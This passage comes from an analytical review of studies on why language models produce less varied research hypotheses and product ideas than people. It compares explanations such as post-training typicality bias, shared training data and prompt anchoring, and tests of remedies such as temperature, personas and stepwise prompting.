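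*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared papers published in 2026 with other 2026 papers from the same area. In machine learning systems, 28% of the papers had a match on the problem they addressed, but only 4% had a match on their approach. People, like the models, share problems much more often than methods. The gap may be larger for the models, but Tang and Yang's figures aren't enough to tell.

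### The narrowest model had the best impact score

Of the five models Tang and Yang tested, GPT-5.4 had the narrowest ideas. Its breadth was 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers, the largest gap of any model. But it was also the only model to match people on the impact proxy, scoring 0.472 against 0.464.

New ideas have no citations, so the impact proxy averages the citation counts of the 20 human papers closest to each idea, adjusted for research area and year. A model that keeps to popular, well-cited topics could therefore score well on impact and badly on breadth. If the proxy tracked real quality, that result would be a reason not to treat breadth as a goal in itself.

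The proxy is weak, however. When Tang and Yang used it to predict the citations of human papers, the correlation was 0.155, so it explains only about 2% of the variation. They also appear to score human papers by their own citations and model ideas by those of their neighbours, so the scores are not directly comparable. The overall figure for model ideas is 0.387, but an average should not be lower than the figures for all five systems, which range from 0.411 to 0.427.

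GPT-5.4 also had a much smaller test than the other models, with 2,400 runs based only on papers from 2022. The breadth result is firmer than the impact result, because the uncertainty range for GPT-5.4's breadth gap does not overlap with any other model's.

### Hypotheses and missing null results

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares hypotheses instead of full research plans. It uses 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine, with some in social science and chemistry. A model extracted each paper's background, the puzzle it addressed and its hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone.

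In one example, the puzzle is why borrowers repay loans more reliably when a group is responsible for each member's debt. The human researchers' hypothesis is that members watch and pressure one another. To keep such answers hidden from the models, Bao and colleagues discarded any background or puzzle containing a sentence too similar to a human hypothesis.

Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, and their hypotheses for the same paper were more alike than those of any other group. The other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two of these could also search the web. The reasoning models' hypotheses differed more from each other, from those of the chat models and from the human ones. Bao and colleagues caution that their data don't support a firm conclusion about whether reasoning models' hypotheses are more or less varied than people's.

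The models also rarely proposed null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. For the loans, a null hypothesis might be that shared responsibility makes no difference after accounting for who chooses to join a group. People seldom propose such hypotheses either, but all 26 models did so less often, including the two that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that models have few examples to learn from, because scientists often leave null results unpublished.

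This gap would be easy to miss with an embedding. "Shared responsibility raises repayment" and "shared responsibility does not raise repayment" use nearly the same words, so their embeddings may be very similar. A pool could have a high mean distance between ideas and still contain hardly any null hypotheses.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. The prompt asked for "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, and null results are hard to publish. Many puzzles also presuppose an effect, as the question about loans does. The human researchers had finished their studies, and some may have framed a hypothesis around a null result they already had. A prompt that asked for hypotheses predicting either an effect or no effect would show whether models fail to think of null hypotheses or judge them unsuitable.

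### Does reasoning narrow ideas or widen them?

Bao and colleagues found more variety among reasoning models, but Chen and colleagues found less when they switched on the thinking mode of two models. In this mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

| | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking off | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
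| Bridge motivations | 49.7% | 71.1% | 52.2% | 59.1% |
| Synthesis methods | 38.7% | 52.2% | 22.5% | 30.7% |
| Entropy of motivations | 0.658 | 0.481 | 0.683 | 0.620 |
| Entropy of methods | 0.734 | 0.649 | 0.845 | 0.823 |

The effect was large for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and modest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also differed between fields. On the *Nature Communications* papers, thinking slightly raised the entropy of methods, from 0.635 to 0.657 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.652 to 0.680 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Synthesis had been a fairly small category in that field, and thinking increased it, which made the categories more even. Even so, the mix of methods moved further from the human mix for Qwen3-8B and barely changed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

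Chen and colleagues count kinds of idea, while Bao and colleagues measure distance between embeddings. If one model connected the loan puzzle with game theory and another connected it with the way ant colonies punish cheats, the ideas' embeddings would be far apart, but both ideas would be bridges. The two results could both be correct, because a model that reasons for longer could find more remote subjects to connect and still propose a bridge every time.

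Bao and colleagues measured how much ground each group covers after reducing the embeddings to two or three dimensions with t-SNE. This weakens the comparison, because t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances. They got the same result with UMAP, a similar program that also distorts larger distances. Their comparison of hypotheses for the same paper is more convincing because it uses cosine similarity directly.

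The choice of models probably matters more than the measure. Chen and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the same model, whereas Bao and colleagues compared separate models that also differ in size, age and training. Their chat models include very small ones such as Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3B, while their reasoning models include OpenAI's o1 and o3. They say that size alone does not explain the difference, but they did not test any of their reasoning models with reasoning switched off.

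In a third test, Wang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models and measured diversity with embeddings. Across four models released in 2026, average diversity fell from 0.424 to 0.413. It fell in three models and rose in Gemma. The average quality score from a model judge rose from 5.71 to 6.04 out of 10, with gains for all four.

Wang and colleagues found slightly less diversity with reasoning. If the measure alone explained the conflict, they should have found more, as Bao and colleagues did. Part of the drop may come from the settings, because a tighter limit on which words the model can choose can reduce variety by itself. With reasoning on, they restricted the model to the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability, but with reasoning off they left this setting at its default.

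The tests that change only the reasoning mode suggest that reasoning usually makes a single model's ideas somewhat narrower, and sometimes better. The narrowing can be severe in a small model or almost absent in another, and Gemma is a clear exception. Bao and colleagues' result is better evidence about the reasoning models available in 2025 than about the effect of reasoning itself. Those models' hypotheses overlapped less than the chat models' did, which is a practical reason to use several reasoning models.

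### Are published papers a fair yardstick?

Published papers have been through a long selection process. Researchers probably dropped other ideas first, some because the experiments failed and others because someone else had already published them. Reviewers then rejected papers that seemed too familiar. The model ideas had gone through little or none of this selection, and even the frameworks that critique and rank their own proposals never ran an experiment. A fairer human sample would be the ideas that researchers write down before they start work.

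Selection removes repeats, which makes the human papers look more diverse, but it may also remove odd ideas and unfashionable topics, which would make them look less diverse. The students who thought up products in Kornish and Ulrich's study faced no such selection and still repeated each other very little. That suggests human variety does not depend entirely on selection, although inventing products is quite different from planning research.

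Another difference is that the papers in each study come from thousands of research teams, each with its own training, equipment and interests. A single scientist who had to write 11,683 proposals would also reuse a few favourite approaches. These studies therefore can't show that a model's ideas are less varied than one person's.

All nine of Chen and colleagues' models produced bridges at least 47% of the time, so bridges would make up at least 47% of any mixture of their ideas. In Tang and Yang's data, the average distance between ideas from different language models was 0.570, below the 0.599 for human papers. Adding models broadens the pool a little, but models differ from one another less than research teams do. For a lab that wants a broad pool, this matters more than whether a model could beat a single scientist.

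Zhong and colleagues address some of these problems by treating each research community as a group. They gave models access only to literature published through 2025 in four areas of computer science and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. A model judge then compared the proposals with papers published in the first eight months of 2026. For a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another.

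On average, the proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched each other. The human authors had an advantage because they could respond to events and publications from 2026 that the models couldn't search for. The human papers also far outnumbered the 300 proposals in a standard pool, which gave each paper more chances of a match. But when Zhong and colleagues enlarged some pools to the size of the human collection, the matching levelled off well below the human level.

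The idea diversity score measures how little each idea shares with its closest neighbours in the pool. In machine learning systems, the human papers scored 85.0 out of 100. When the models could choose any topic in the area, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 16.9 and K2 Horizon 48.6. With assigned topics and access to earlier proposals, K2 Horizon reached 84.6. The difference in pool size favours the models here, because an idea is less likely to have a close neighbour among 300 proposals than among 5,188 papers. But K2 Horizon's score rose from 48.6 to 84.6 between pools of equal size, so much of the narrowness came from the model's choice of topic.

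One example shows how ideas can address the same problem in different ways. Some large models consist of many parts called experts, and loading an expert that isn't already in fast memory takes time. The human paper proposes training the model to favour experts it has used recently. One proposal from a language model leaves the large model unchanged and adds a system that predicts which experts it will need. Another proposal from the same language model makes almost the same change as the human paper. The language model could evidently produce the human approach, but did so in only one of the two proposals.

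Proposals that differ from human papers could still be good ideas that people had overlooked. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Proposals with no human counterpart averaged 46.6 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for proposals that had one and about 70 for the 2026 papers. But the reviewers labelled 86% of the model proposals as AI-generated, so the test was hardly blind, and averages reveal little about whether a large pool contains a few excellent proposals.

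Matching human papers is not a measure of quality either. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model in the study, but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings. Vague proposals may be easier to match. Similarly, among the models Tang and Yang tested, the small and fairly old Llama-3.1-8B came closest to the human papers in covering the next year's keywords.

Finally, most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The newest models that Bao and colleagues tested are from 2025. Four of Tang and Yang's five models have 35 billion or fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Zhong and colleagues include models released as late as September 2026, but none of the largest closed ones.

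The results so far don't show that larger or newer models reliably produce a broader range of ideas. Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models, each from the same family, and in every pair the larger model produced less varied motivations. Zhong and colleagues found that the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four newer ones, even though the newer ones might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. However, Wang and colleagues compared the 2025 and 2026 versions of four model families and found that average diversity rose by 0.027 when the models worked without literature, more than twice the drop they measured when they switched reasoning on.

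## Explanations for why models repeat the same ideas

A language model starts as a base model, which learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train it to be an assistant that follows instructions, a stage called post-training. Post-training may narrow the model's ideas, but the narrowness could also come from the base model's training text, much of which is probably the same at every company. A third possibility is anchoring, where every answer stays close to what is in the prompt.

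These three explanations could all be true, but they lead to different predictions. If post-training causes the repetition, base models should produce more varied ideas than the post-trained models built from them. If shared training text causes it, models from different companies should produce similar ideas, and mixing them should add little variety. If anchoring causes it, changing what the prompt contains should change the ideas.

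### A preference for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the repetition to the ratings that developers use in post-training. Raters compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to like familiar, easy-to-read text, so the ratings reward an answer for being typical as well as for being good. The paper calls this typicality bias.

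Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability after training. Zhang and colleagues assume that

reward(y) = true reward(y) + α ln p(y)

where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Training looks for the highest average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the distance between q and p (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The penalty stops the model from drifting too far from the base model. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so reward(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

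q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(reward(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand sides still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Substituting the first formula gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ exp(true reward(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If raters favour typical text at all, α is positive and γ is above 1. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

Suppose a base model has three ideas for getting a chatbot to state how sure it is, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If all three have the same true reward, the true-reward term cancels out, and the new probabilities depend only on the base model's probabilities raised to a power. If α equals β, that power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

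| | Base model | Power 2 | Power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again and compare the answers | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Examine the model's internal activity | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Have a second model argue back | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Chance that two draws match | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

A better idea can still overcome the bias. With β equal to 1 and no bias, the third idea would need a true reward 0.92 higher than the first to come up as often. At power 2, it would need a true reward 1.83 higher. The bias therefore matters most when ideas are nearly tied, which may be common with research ideas, since short proposals are hard to judge before anyone has run the experiment.

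To test whether raters favor typical answers, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. In four other preference datasets, some labelled by a model instead of people, the more typical answer was preferred 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

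These results are evidence of a bias, but raters may have had good reasons for some of it. Clear writing makes an answer more helpful, and a base model probably also assigns it a higher probability. The test also measures how typical the wording is, and raters who prefer conventional wording don't necessarily prefer conventional ideas.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. The estimates of α are 0.57 and 0.65, but Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.6 on the average is equivalent to only 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, γ would be 1.03, far too small to explain severe repetition, and with β at 0.01 it would be 1.3. The derivation is convincing about the direction of the effect, but these estimates don't show that the effect is large.

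### Are base models more varied?

Base models usually produce more varied text than models that have been trained further, at least in writing other than research ideas. Zhang and colleagues had several versions of Tulu 3, an open model, continue poems. Diversity, measured as average cosine distance, was 45.4% for the base model. It fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the drop came before preference training began, so biased ratings at that stage can't explain that part of it.

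The example answers used in fine-tuning may matter more. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed three branches of another open model, Olmo 3, on 15 tasks that included summaries, mathematics, code and stories. One branch was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, and lost 62% of the base model's diversity at that stage. The second used examples from a wider range of sources. Its diversity was 38% below the base model's after fine-tuning and fell a further 23 points in preference training. The third skipped fine-tuning and preference training, went straight to reinforcement learning, and kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

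The second branch started from the first branch's fine-tuned model, so training on the broader examples restored some of the lost variety. The branches differ in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that fine-tuning does not inherently make a model's output less varied. Depending on the model and the data, it can make the output too varied.

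Springer, Advani and colleagues, in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tried to prevent the loss of diversity that occurs during post-training. They trained models on documents paired with descriptions of their content, and preserved the range of descriptions during post-training. The model can then generate a description from that range and write an answer to fit it. This reduced the loss of diversity by up to a factor of six compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which is good evidence that the training method causes much of the loss. They also found that larger models lost more diversity under ordinary fine-tuning.

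Some of the variety lost in training isn't worth keeping. On the story task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Vendi score of 16 stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the first two branches, but a model judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the base version of Llama-3-8B was about three times as diverse as the trained version on open-ended requests but scored about a sixth as high on quality.

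One objection is that base models can be just as repetitive with certain prompts. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked three base models to complete metaphors such as "time is a ...". With a bare prompt, Llama 3.1 gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot might, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. In the same test, OLMo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers, and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

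Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples. Thirty showed how to lay out a metaphor, but none used the topics the researchers later tested. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics. Adding one example of a favoured comparison raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river.

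They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens existing favourites but doesn't introduce new ones. The claim that it introduces no new ones is too strong, because their own model learned an implausible comparison for time after five to seven repetitions. The base model results are also harder to interpret because recent training data probably contains a lot of chatbot text, so a prompt that sounds like a chatbot may bring out what other trained models wrote. Still, the experiment suggests that a base model's variety comes partly from uncertainty about what kind of document it is completing. Post-training removes that uncertainty in advance, and the favourites then become visible.

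Models may still be able to produce the other answers. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work in which trained models repeatedly gave the same answer when asked for a random draw, although they could describe the correct distribution in a single reply. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities, relies on this ability.

### Do models from different companies agree?

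The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models, each of which answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some of the most similar pairs came from different companies. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a phone case.

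Jiang and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but suggest that companies may share data sources or train their models on text written by other models. The second possibility is realistic, since the Olmo 3 models were trained on examples written by models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. They also re-examined the main example from Jiang and colleagues, metaphors about time, which the original paper describes as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned anything related to weaving. The rest were scattered over many other comparisons. The models did agree strongly on one answer, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river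 since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) covers 23 models and 13 languages and adds the human comparison that the original paper lacked. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and about 0.657 between answers from different people. Switching models therefore closed roughly half of the gap between one model and a group of people, which is more than one would expect if shared data explained everything, though the remaining gap is substantial.

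Agreement between companies' models doesn't rule out post-training as a cause, because post-training can strengthen preferences the models already share. Suppose a second company's base model gives the three ideas in the earlier example probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The chance that one draw from each model matches is 0.37. If both companies' training squares the probabilities and rescales them, the chance rises to 0.46. But if the second model has the opposite preferences, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same training lowers the chance from 0.29 to 0.19. Sharpening increases agreement only if the models already have similar favourites, so agreement between companies points to something shared, either in the original text or in the examples and ratings used later.

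### Anchoring on the prompt

Fortier and colleagues also found that examples in a prompt can steer base models' answers. Well-known metaphors, such as life as a journey, made the answers more alike. Less common or implausible examples made them somewhat more varied. Examples about nature shifted the answers towards mist, seeds and fog.

If the same is true of research ideas, worked examples could narrow a pool even when the model knows many other approaches. Si and colleagues put six examples in every prompt, which may account for some of the similarity among the 4,000 seed ideas. Retrieved papers could have a similar effect, especially if the search keeps returning the same few. But anchoring can't easily explain why a simple request for a metaphor about time produces so many river metaphors, since that prompt contains almost nothing to anchor on.

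### Evidence from research ideas

Most of these experiments used poems, metaphors, stories or general requests. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on research ideas in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 papers, half on AI for materials science and half on biology. Each model proposed a new hypothesis ten times per paper.

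| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity, different models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Similarity, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Vendi score, ten hypotheses from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Vendi score, one hypothesis from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Vendi score, hypotheses about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

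Using ten models instead of one raised the Vendi score by only about a fifth to a quarter. Using models from different companies added little beyond using different models, so most of what the models have in common isn't specific to one company. This fits the shared-data explanation, as does Chen, Zhao and Cohan's finding that all nine of their models favoured ideas that bridge separate lines of work. *IDEAFix* (2026), a test on creative design briefs, similarly found that models from several companies leaned heavily towards digital technology, even when the prompts made individual ideas more novel.

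But every model in Bisht and colleagues' experiment read the same paper before answering, so anchoring on that paper could explain part of the similarity. The much higher scores for ten different papers don't show whether it did, because hypotheses about different subjects would differ anyway. The experiment also had no human group for comparison, and ten scientists who had just read the same paper might propose overlapping follow-up studies too.

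Bisht and colleagues attribute much of the repetition to preference training. They add that the published literature favours established approaches, so a model asked for new battery materials may keep returning to the families that dominate existing papers. Their experiment can't separate these causes because all 12 models had been through post-training. Chen, Tong and colleagues likewise conclude that stronger alignment makes research proposals less diverse, but they compared finished models that also differ in size, data and design.

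None of these studies compares a base model with its post-trained version on research ideas, which would be the most direct test of post-training's effect. The comparison would be awkward to run because a base model needs examples or a carefully worded opening before it will write a usable proposal, and in Fortier and colleagues' experiments those additions were enough to make base models repeat themselves.

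## Experiments with prompts, temperature and personas

If training has hidden a model's less common ideas without removing them, a different setting or prompt might bring them out. Researchers have tried many such changes on single models, and some greatly increase diversity. Nearly all the tests used consumer products, stories or general questions instead of research ideas, and several did not measure quality.

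### Raising the temperature

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas in each of 99 separate sessions, and gave 99 people the same task. A language model then sorted every idea by its fitness goal (such as strength or recovery), the psychological need it meets (such as fun or convenience) and its form (such as an app or a wearable device). These three dimensions have 28 categories in total and allow 810 combinations. For example, a portable dumbbell set for use on holiday combines strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

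| 990 ideas from each source | Categories | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, temperature 1.0 | 22 | 89 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 1.5 | 23 | 97 |
| People | 28 | 209 |

The higher temperature closed only about 7% of the gap in combinations. At a temperature of 2.0, the text was garbled so often that Deng and colleagues could not sort it reliably.

Temperature T raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results. A temperature above 1 reverses the kind of sharpening described in the previous section, but it affects every word, and only a few words decide what the idea is. Suppose that at temperature 1 each word has a 1% chance of spoiling the sentence. A 30-word idea then has no such word 74% of the time. At temperature 1.5 the chance per word rises to 4.5%, and the share of unspoiled ideas falls to 25%. At 2.0 the figures are 9% and 6%.

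Results at lower temperatures were similar. In the product study by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4o's average cosine distance rose from 0.618 at temperature 0 to 0.679 at temperature 1, compared with 0.773 for people. Neither study scored idea quality at each temperature. Some newer models, including GPT-5.6-sol, don't let the user change the temperature.

One way to avoid garbled text is to raise the temperature only for a short plan. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method in which the model brainstorms a plan at temperature 1.2, and a second call writes it out at the default temperature. Any variety then comes from the plans, and the finished text stays readable.

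### Thirty-five prompts from 2024

Meincke and colleagues ran an early comparison of 35 prompts, using GPT-4 to generate ideas for products aimed at college students. For most of the prompts, they generated ten pools of 100 ideas and measured the average similarity between ideas within each pool, with lower similarity indicating more diversity.

| Prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Students, for comparison | 0.243 |
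| Work in steps (newer version of GPT-4) | 0.255 |
| "Extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
| Steve Jobs | 0.368 |
| Offer of a $200 tip | 0.374 |
| Plain request | 0.377 |
| "The most boring person alive" | 0.383 |
| Advice from *Harvard Business Review* | 0.387 |
| Earlier ideas as good examples | 0.403 |
| Examples with their similarity scores | 0.432 |

Most of the prompts made little difference, but those that included examples made the ideas more alike, as the anchoring explanation predicts. Three prompts already demanded the most novel ideas ever seen, and adding that it was "extremely important that these ideas be diverse and bold" made the ideas more similar for all three. For the creative entrepreneur prompt, similarity rose from 0.354 to 0.393.

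In the table, the prompt to work in steps has a clear lead over the plain request, but it also ran on a newer version of GPT-4. When Meincke and colleagues compared the two prompts on the same model, working in steps raised the estimated total of distinct ideas by only about a quarter, and the advantage faded after roughly 750 ideas. They also dropped about 15% of the runs because the model skipped the revision step, so a user who keeps every run would probably see a smaller gain.

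They did not measure quality, and they warn that adding worse ideas can make a pool more diverse. Their most useful finding may be that pools from different prompts overlapped little, at least among the first 50 ideas in each. A lab could therefore combine several small pools instead of looking for the best prompt.

### Repetition between sessions and within them

Deng and colleagues' main contribution is to separate two reasons a pool of ideas becomes repetitive. The first is that a model draws on the same mixture of many people's knowledge in every new session. Individual people each know a different small part of what people know collectively, which Deng and colleagues call knowledge partitioning. A birdwatcher might think of a hiking app that follows seasonal migrations, while a software engineer who prefers sitting down might turn exercise into a game.

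The second mechanism is fixation, in which earlier ideas influence later ones. If a session opens with a device that tracks progress, the later ideas may also combine sensors with feedback, because the model generates each idea with the earlier ones in its context. People also fixate on their early ideas.

To measure partitioning, the study took the first idea from each of ten sessions and counted the categories these ideas covered. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories. People's first ideas covered 14.3 on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6-sol, the newest of the models, covered only 4.2, so nearly all its sessions began with the same kind of product.

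The study measured fixation by counting how many new categories each further idea added within a session, up to a maximum of three. The average was 1.02 for both people and GPT-4o, 0.99 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.90 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A ten-idea session with GPT-4o was therefore about as varied as one person's list, but GPT-4o's ideas were less varied than a crowd's because its sessions resembled one another. Comparisons with published papers could not separate variety within a session from similarity between sessions, because the papers came from thousands of teams.

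Opening a new session for each idea is a poor way to get variety. When Terwiesch and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, the average distance between ideas was 0.452, compared with 0.679 for ideas taken from batches of 100.

### A different persona for each session

If sessions start with similar ideas, giving each a different persona might make their ideas more varied. Deng and colleagues compared two sets of 99 personas, using one persona per session. The "creative" set was mostly founders and investors in the fitness business, such as the founder of the clothing company Lululemon. The "ordinary" set was a random sample from a public collection of invented people, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and a college student who enjoys Zumba. The table shows how many combinations up to 990 ideas covered. The last two rows are for a prompt that makes the model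 work in steps.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6-sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Creative personas | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Steps, no persona | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Steps and ordinary personas | 264 | 263 | 274 |

People covered 208. GPT-4o matched them when given ordinary personas, and all three models covered far more than people did when personas were combined with steps. These large effects held up on models from two companies.

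The personas mainly increased the variety of the first ideas. With ordinary personas, GPT-4o's first ideas covered 14.1 categories, up from 8.7 and close to the human figure. But each further idea added only 0.88 new categories, down from 1.02, because the persona stays in the prompt for the whole session and later ideas keep returning to it.

The advantage of ordinary over creative personas is less certain. Nearly all the creative personas came from one industry, while the ordinary ones included a paleontologist, a hospice nurse supervisor and a hip hop producer. The range of backgrounds may matter more than fame for creativity, so creative people from many fields might have done just as well. The gap was also smaller on GPT-5.6-sol, where a permutation test gave p = 0.07, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

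The same reasoning may explain why the Steve Jobs prompt had so little effect in the 2024 contest. It gave the entire pool one persona, which can shift all the ideas in one direction but can't make them more varied.

Terwiesch and colleagues also found a large gain from using personas to generate product ideas for students. Twenty random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised GPT-4o's average distance from 0.679 to 0.757. Mixing ideas from four companies' models gave about the same result, 0.763. More eccentric personas, including Martians, moved the ideas further from human ones, but the ideas still clustered in different places.

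A second analysis in the same study found the opposite. It measured similarity instead of distance, so higher numbers mean less diversity. It used data from a 2024 experiment by Boussioux and colleagues in which GPT-4 proposed problems and solutions for a circular economy, one that reuses its materials. The experiment used two ways of searching for problems and two for solutions, which gives four comparisons. Random personas made the ideas more alike in all four. Similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560 in one comparison on problems, and from 0.596 to 0.678 in one on solutions. Expert personas lowered it slightly in three comparisons, by at most 0.017, and raised it in the fourth. Human ideas scored 0.254 for problems and 0.382 for solutions.

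The two sets of results differ in the model, the task and the wording of the persona prompts, so it's hard to say which of these reversed the effect. Perhaps the older GPT-4 gave stock answers when assigned an unfamiliar persona. Random personas may not help on a new task, so a lab should check before relying on them.

None of these persona comparisons scored the quality of the ideas. There is some reason to worry about quality, because Terwiesch and colleagues found that the further a human product idea lay from the nearest model idea, the less likely customers were to say they would buy it. This correlation among human ideas is not a test of personas, but it suggests that good products are rare in some of the areas a model rarely covers.

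### Does a persona change the problem or only the wording?

A persona could raise a diversity score without producing a new idea. A model asked to think like a retired librarian might propose the usual fitness tracker with a few words about books. The added words would change the proposal's embedding.

Personas removed all or nearly all near-duplicates from GPT-4o's ideas. At a threshold of 0.8, Deng and colleagues counted 47.8% of its 990 ideas as distinct without personas, 97.9% with ordinary personas and 100% with personas and steps. But the 990 ideas produced with personas and steps covered only 264 combinations of goal, need and form, so many of them must have been the same broad kind of product for a different person.

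The category counts are better evidence of a real change, since rewording an idea should not move it to another category. Personas still more than doubled the number of category combinations. Some of the increase could come from the labelling, if a mention of the persona's hobby led the labelling model to mark an ordinary product as a form of self-expression. Two labelling models agreed least on psychological need, with a kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.75 for product form.

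Terwiesch and colleagues also tested other prompts, which help show what a persona contributes. The baseline is GPT-4o's average distance of 0.679.

| Addition to the task | Average distance |
|---|---|
| A random persona | 0.757 |
| A problem taken from a student's idea | 0.739 |
| A random design constraint | 0.735 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |

A typical constraint was that the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope. The sonnets did not help, which suggests that varied text is not enough by itself. The additions that helped all gave the model something to design for, and giving it a problem that a student had noticed worked nearly as well as giving it a persona. Personas probably work on products largely because they change the need that the product meets.

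This may not carry over to research ideas. The user's need is part of a product idea, so designing for a night-shift nurse rather than a powerlifter can lead to a different product. If the topic is getting a chatbot to state how sure it is, a nurse persona might suggest medical questions and a teacher persona exam questions, while both propose asking the chatbot each question more than once and comparing its answers. Those would be two applications of one method, like the restricted version of the language-switching idea in the first section. Personas with different research training, such as a statistician and a linguist, seem more likely to change the method.

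Chen, Zhao and Cohan's labels could be used to test directly whether personas change how a model develops ideas or only which topics it picks. If about half of the model's motivations were still labelled as bridges with a hundred different personas, the personas would be changing only its topics.

### Working in steps

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to work through a task in stages. In Deng and colleagues' version, the model lists ten short titles, revises them to make them "bolder and more different", and only then describes each product in a sentence. This is meant to reduce fixation, because short titles give the model fewer early details to copy into later ideas, and the revision step asks it to move away from its own pattern. With this prompt, each further idea from GPT-4o added 1.35 new categories, compared with 1.02 without it.

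A similar procedure did not help a group of 83 people. Their 830 ideas covered 184 combinations, compared with 196 for the same number of ideas from people who had not followed it. So the steps seem to help models specifically.

However, part of the model's gain may not come from revising. In the step-by-step condition it produced all ten ideas in one reply, while in the baseline it produced them one at a time. Deng and colleagues therefore also had the model revise ideas it had already written one at a time. For 830 ideas, this raised the number of combinations from 85 to only 103, compared with 152 with the full procedure. With personas, the number rose from 190 to 203, compared with 240. Most of the benefit therefore depends on starting with short titles or on writing the ideas together. Having the model list ten ideas at once without revising them would show which.

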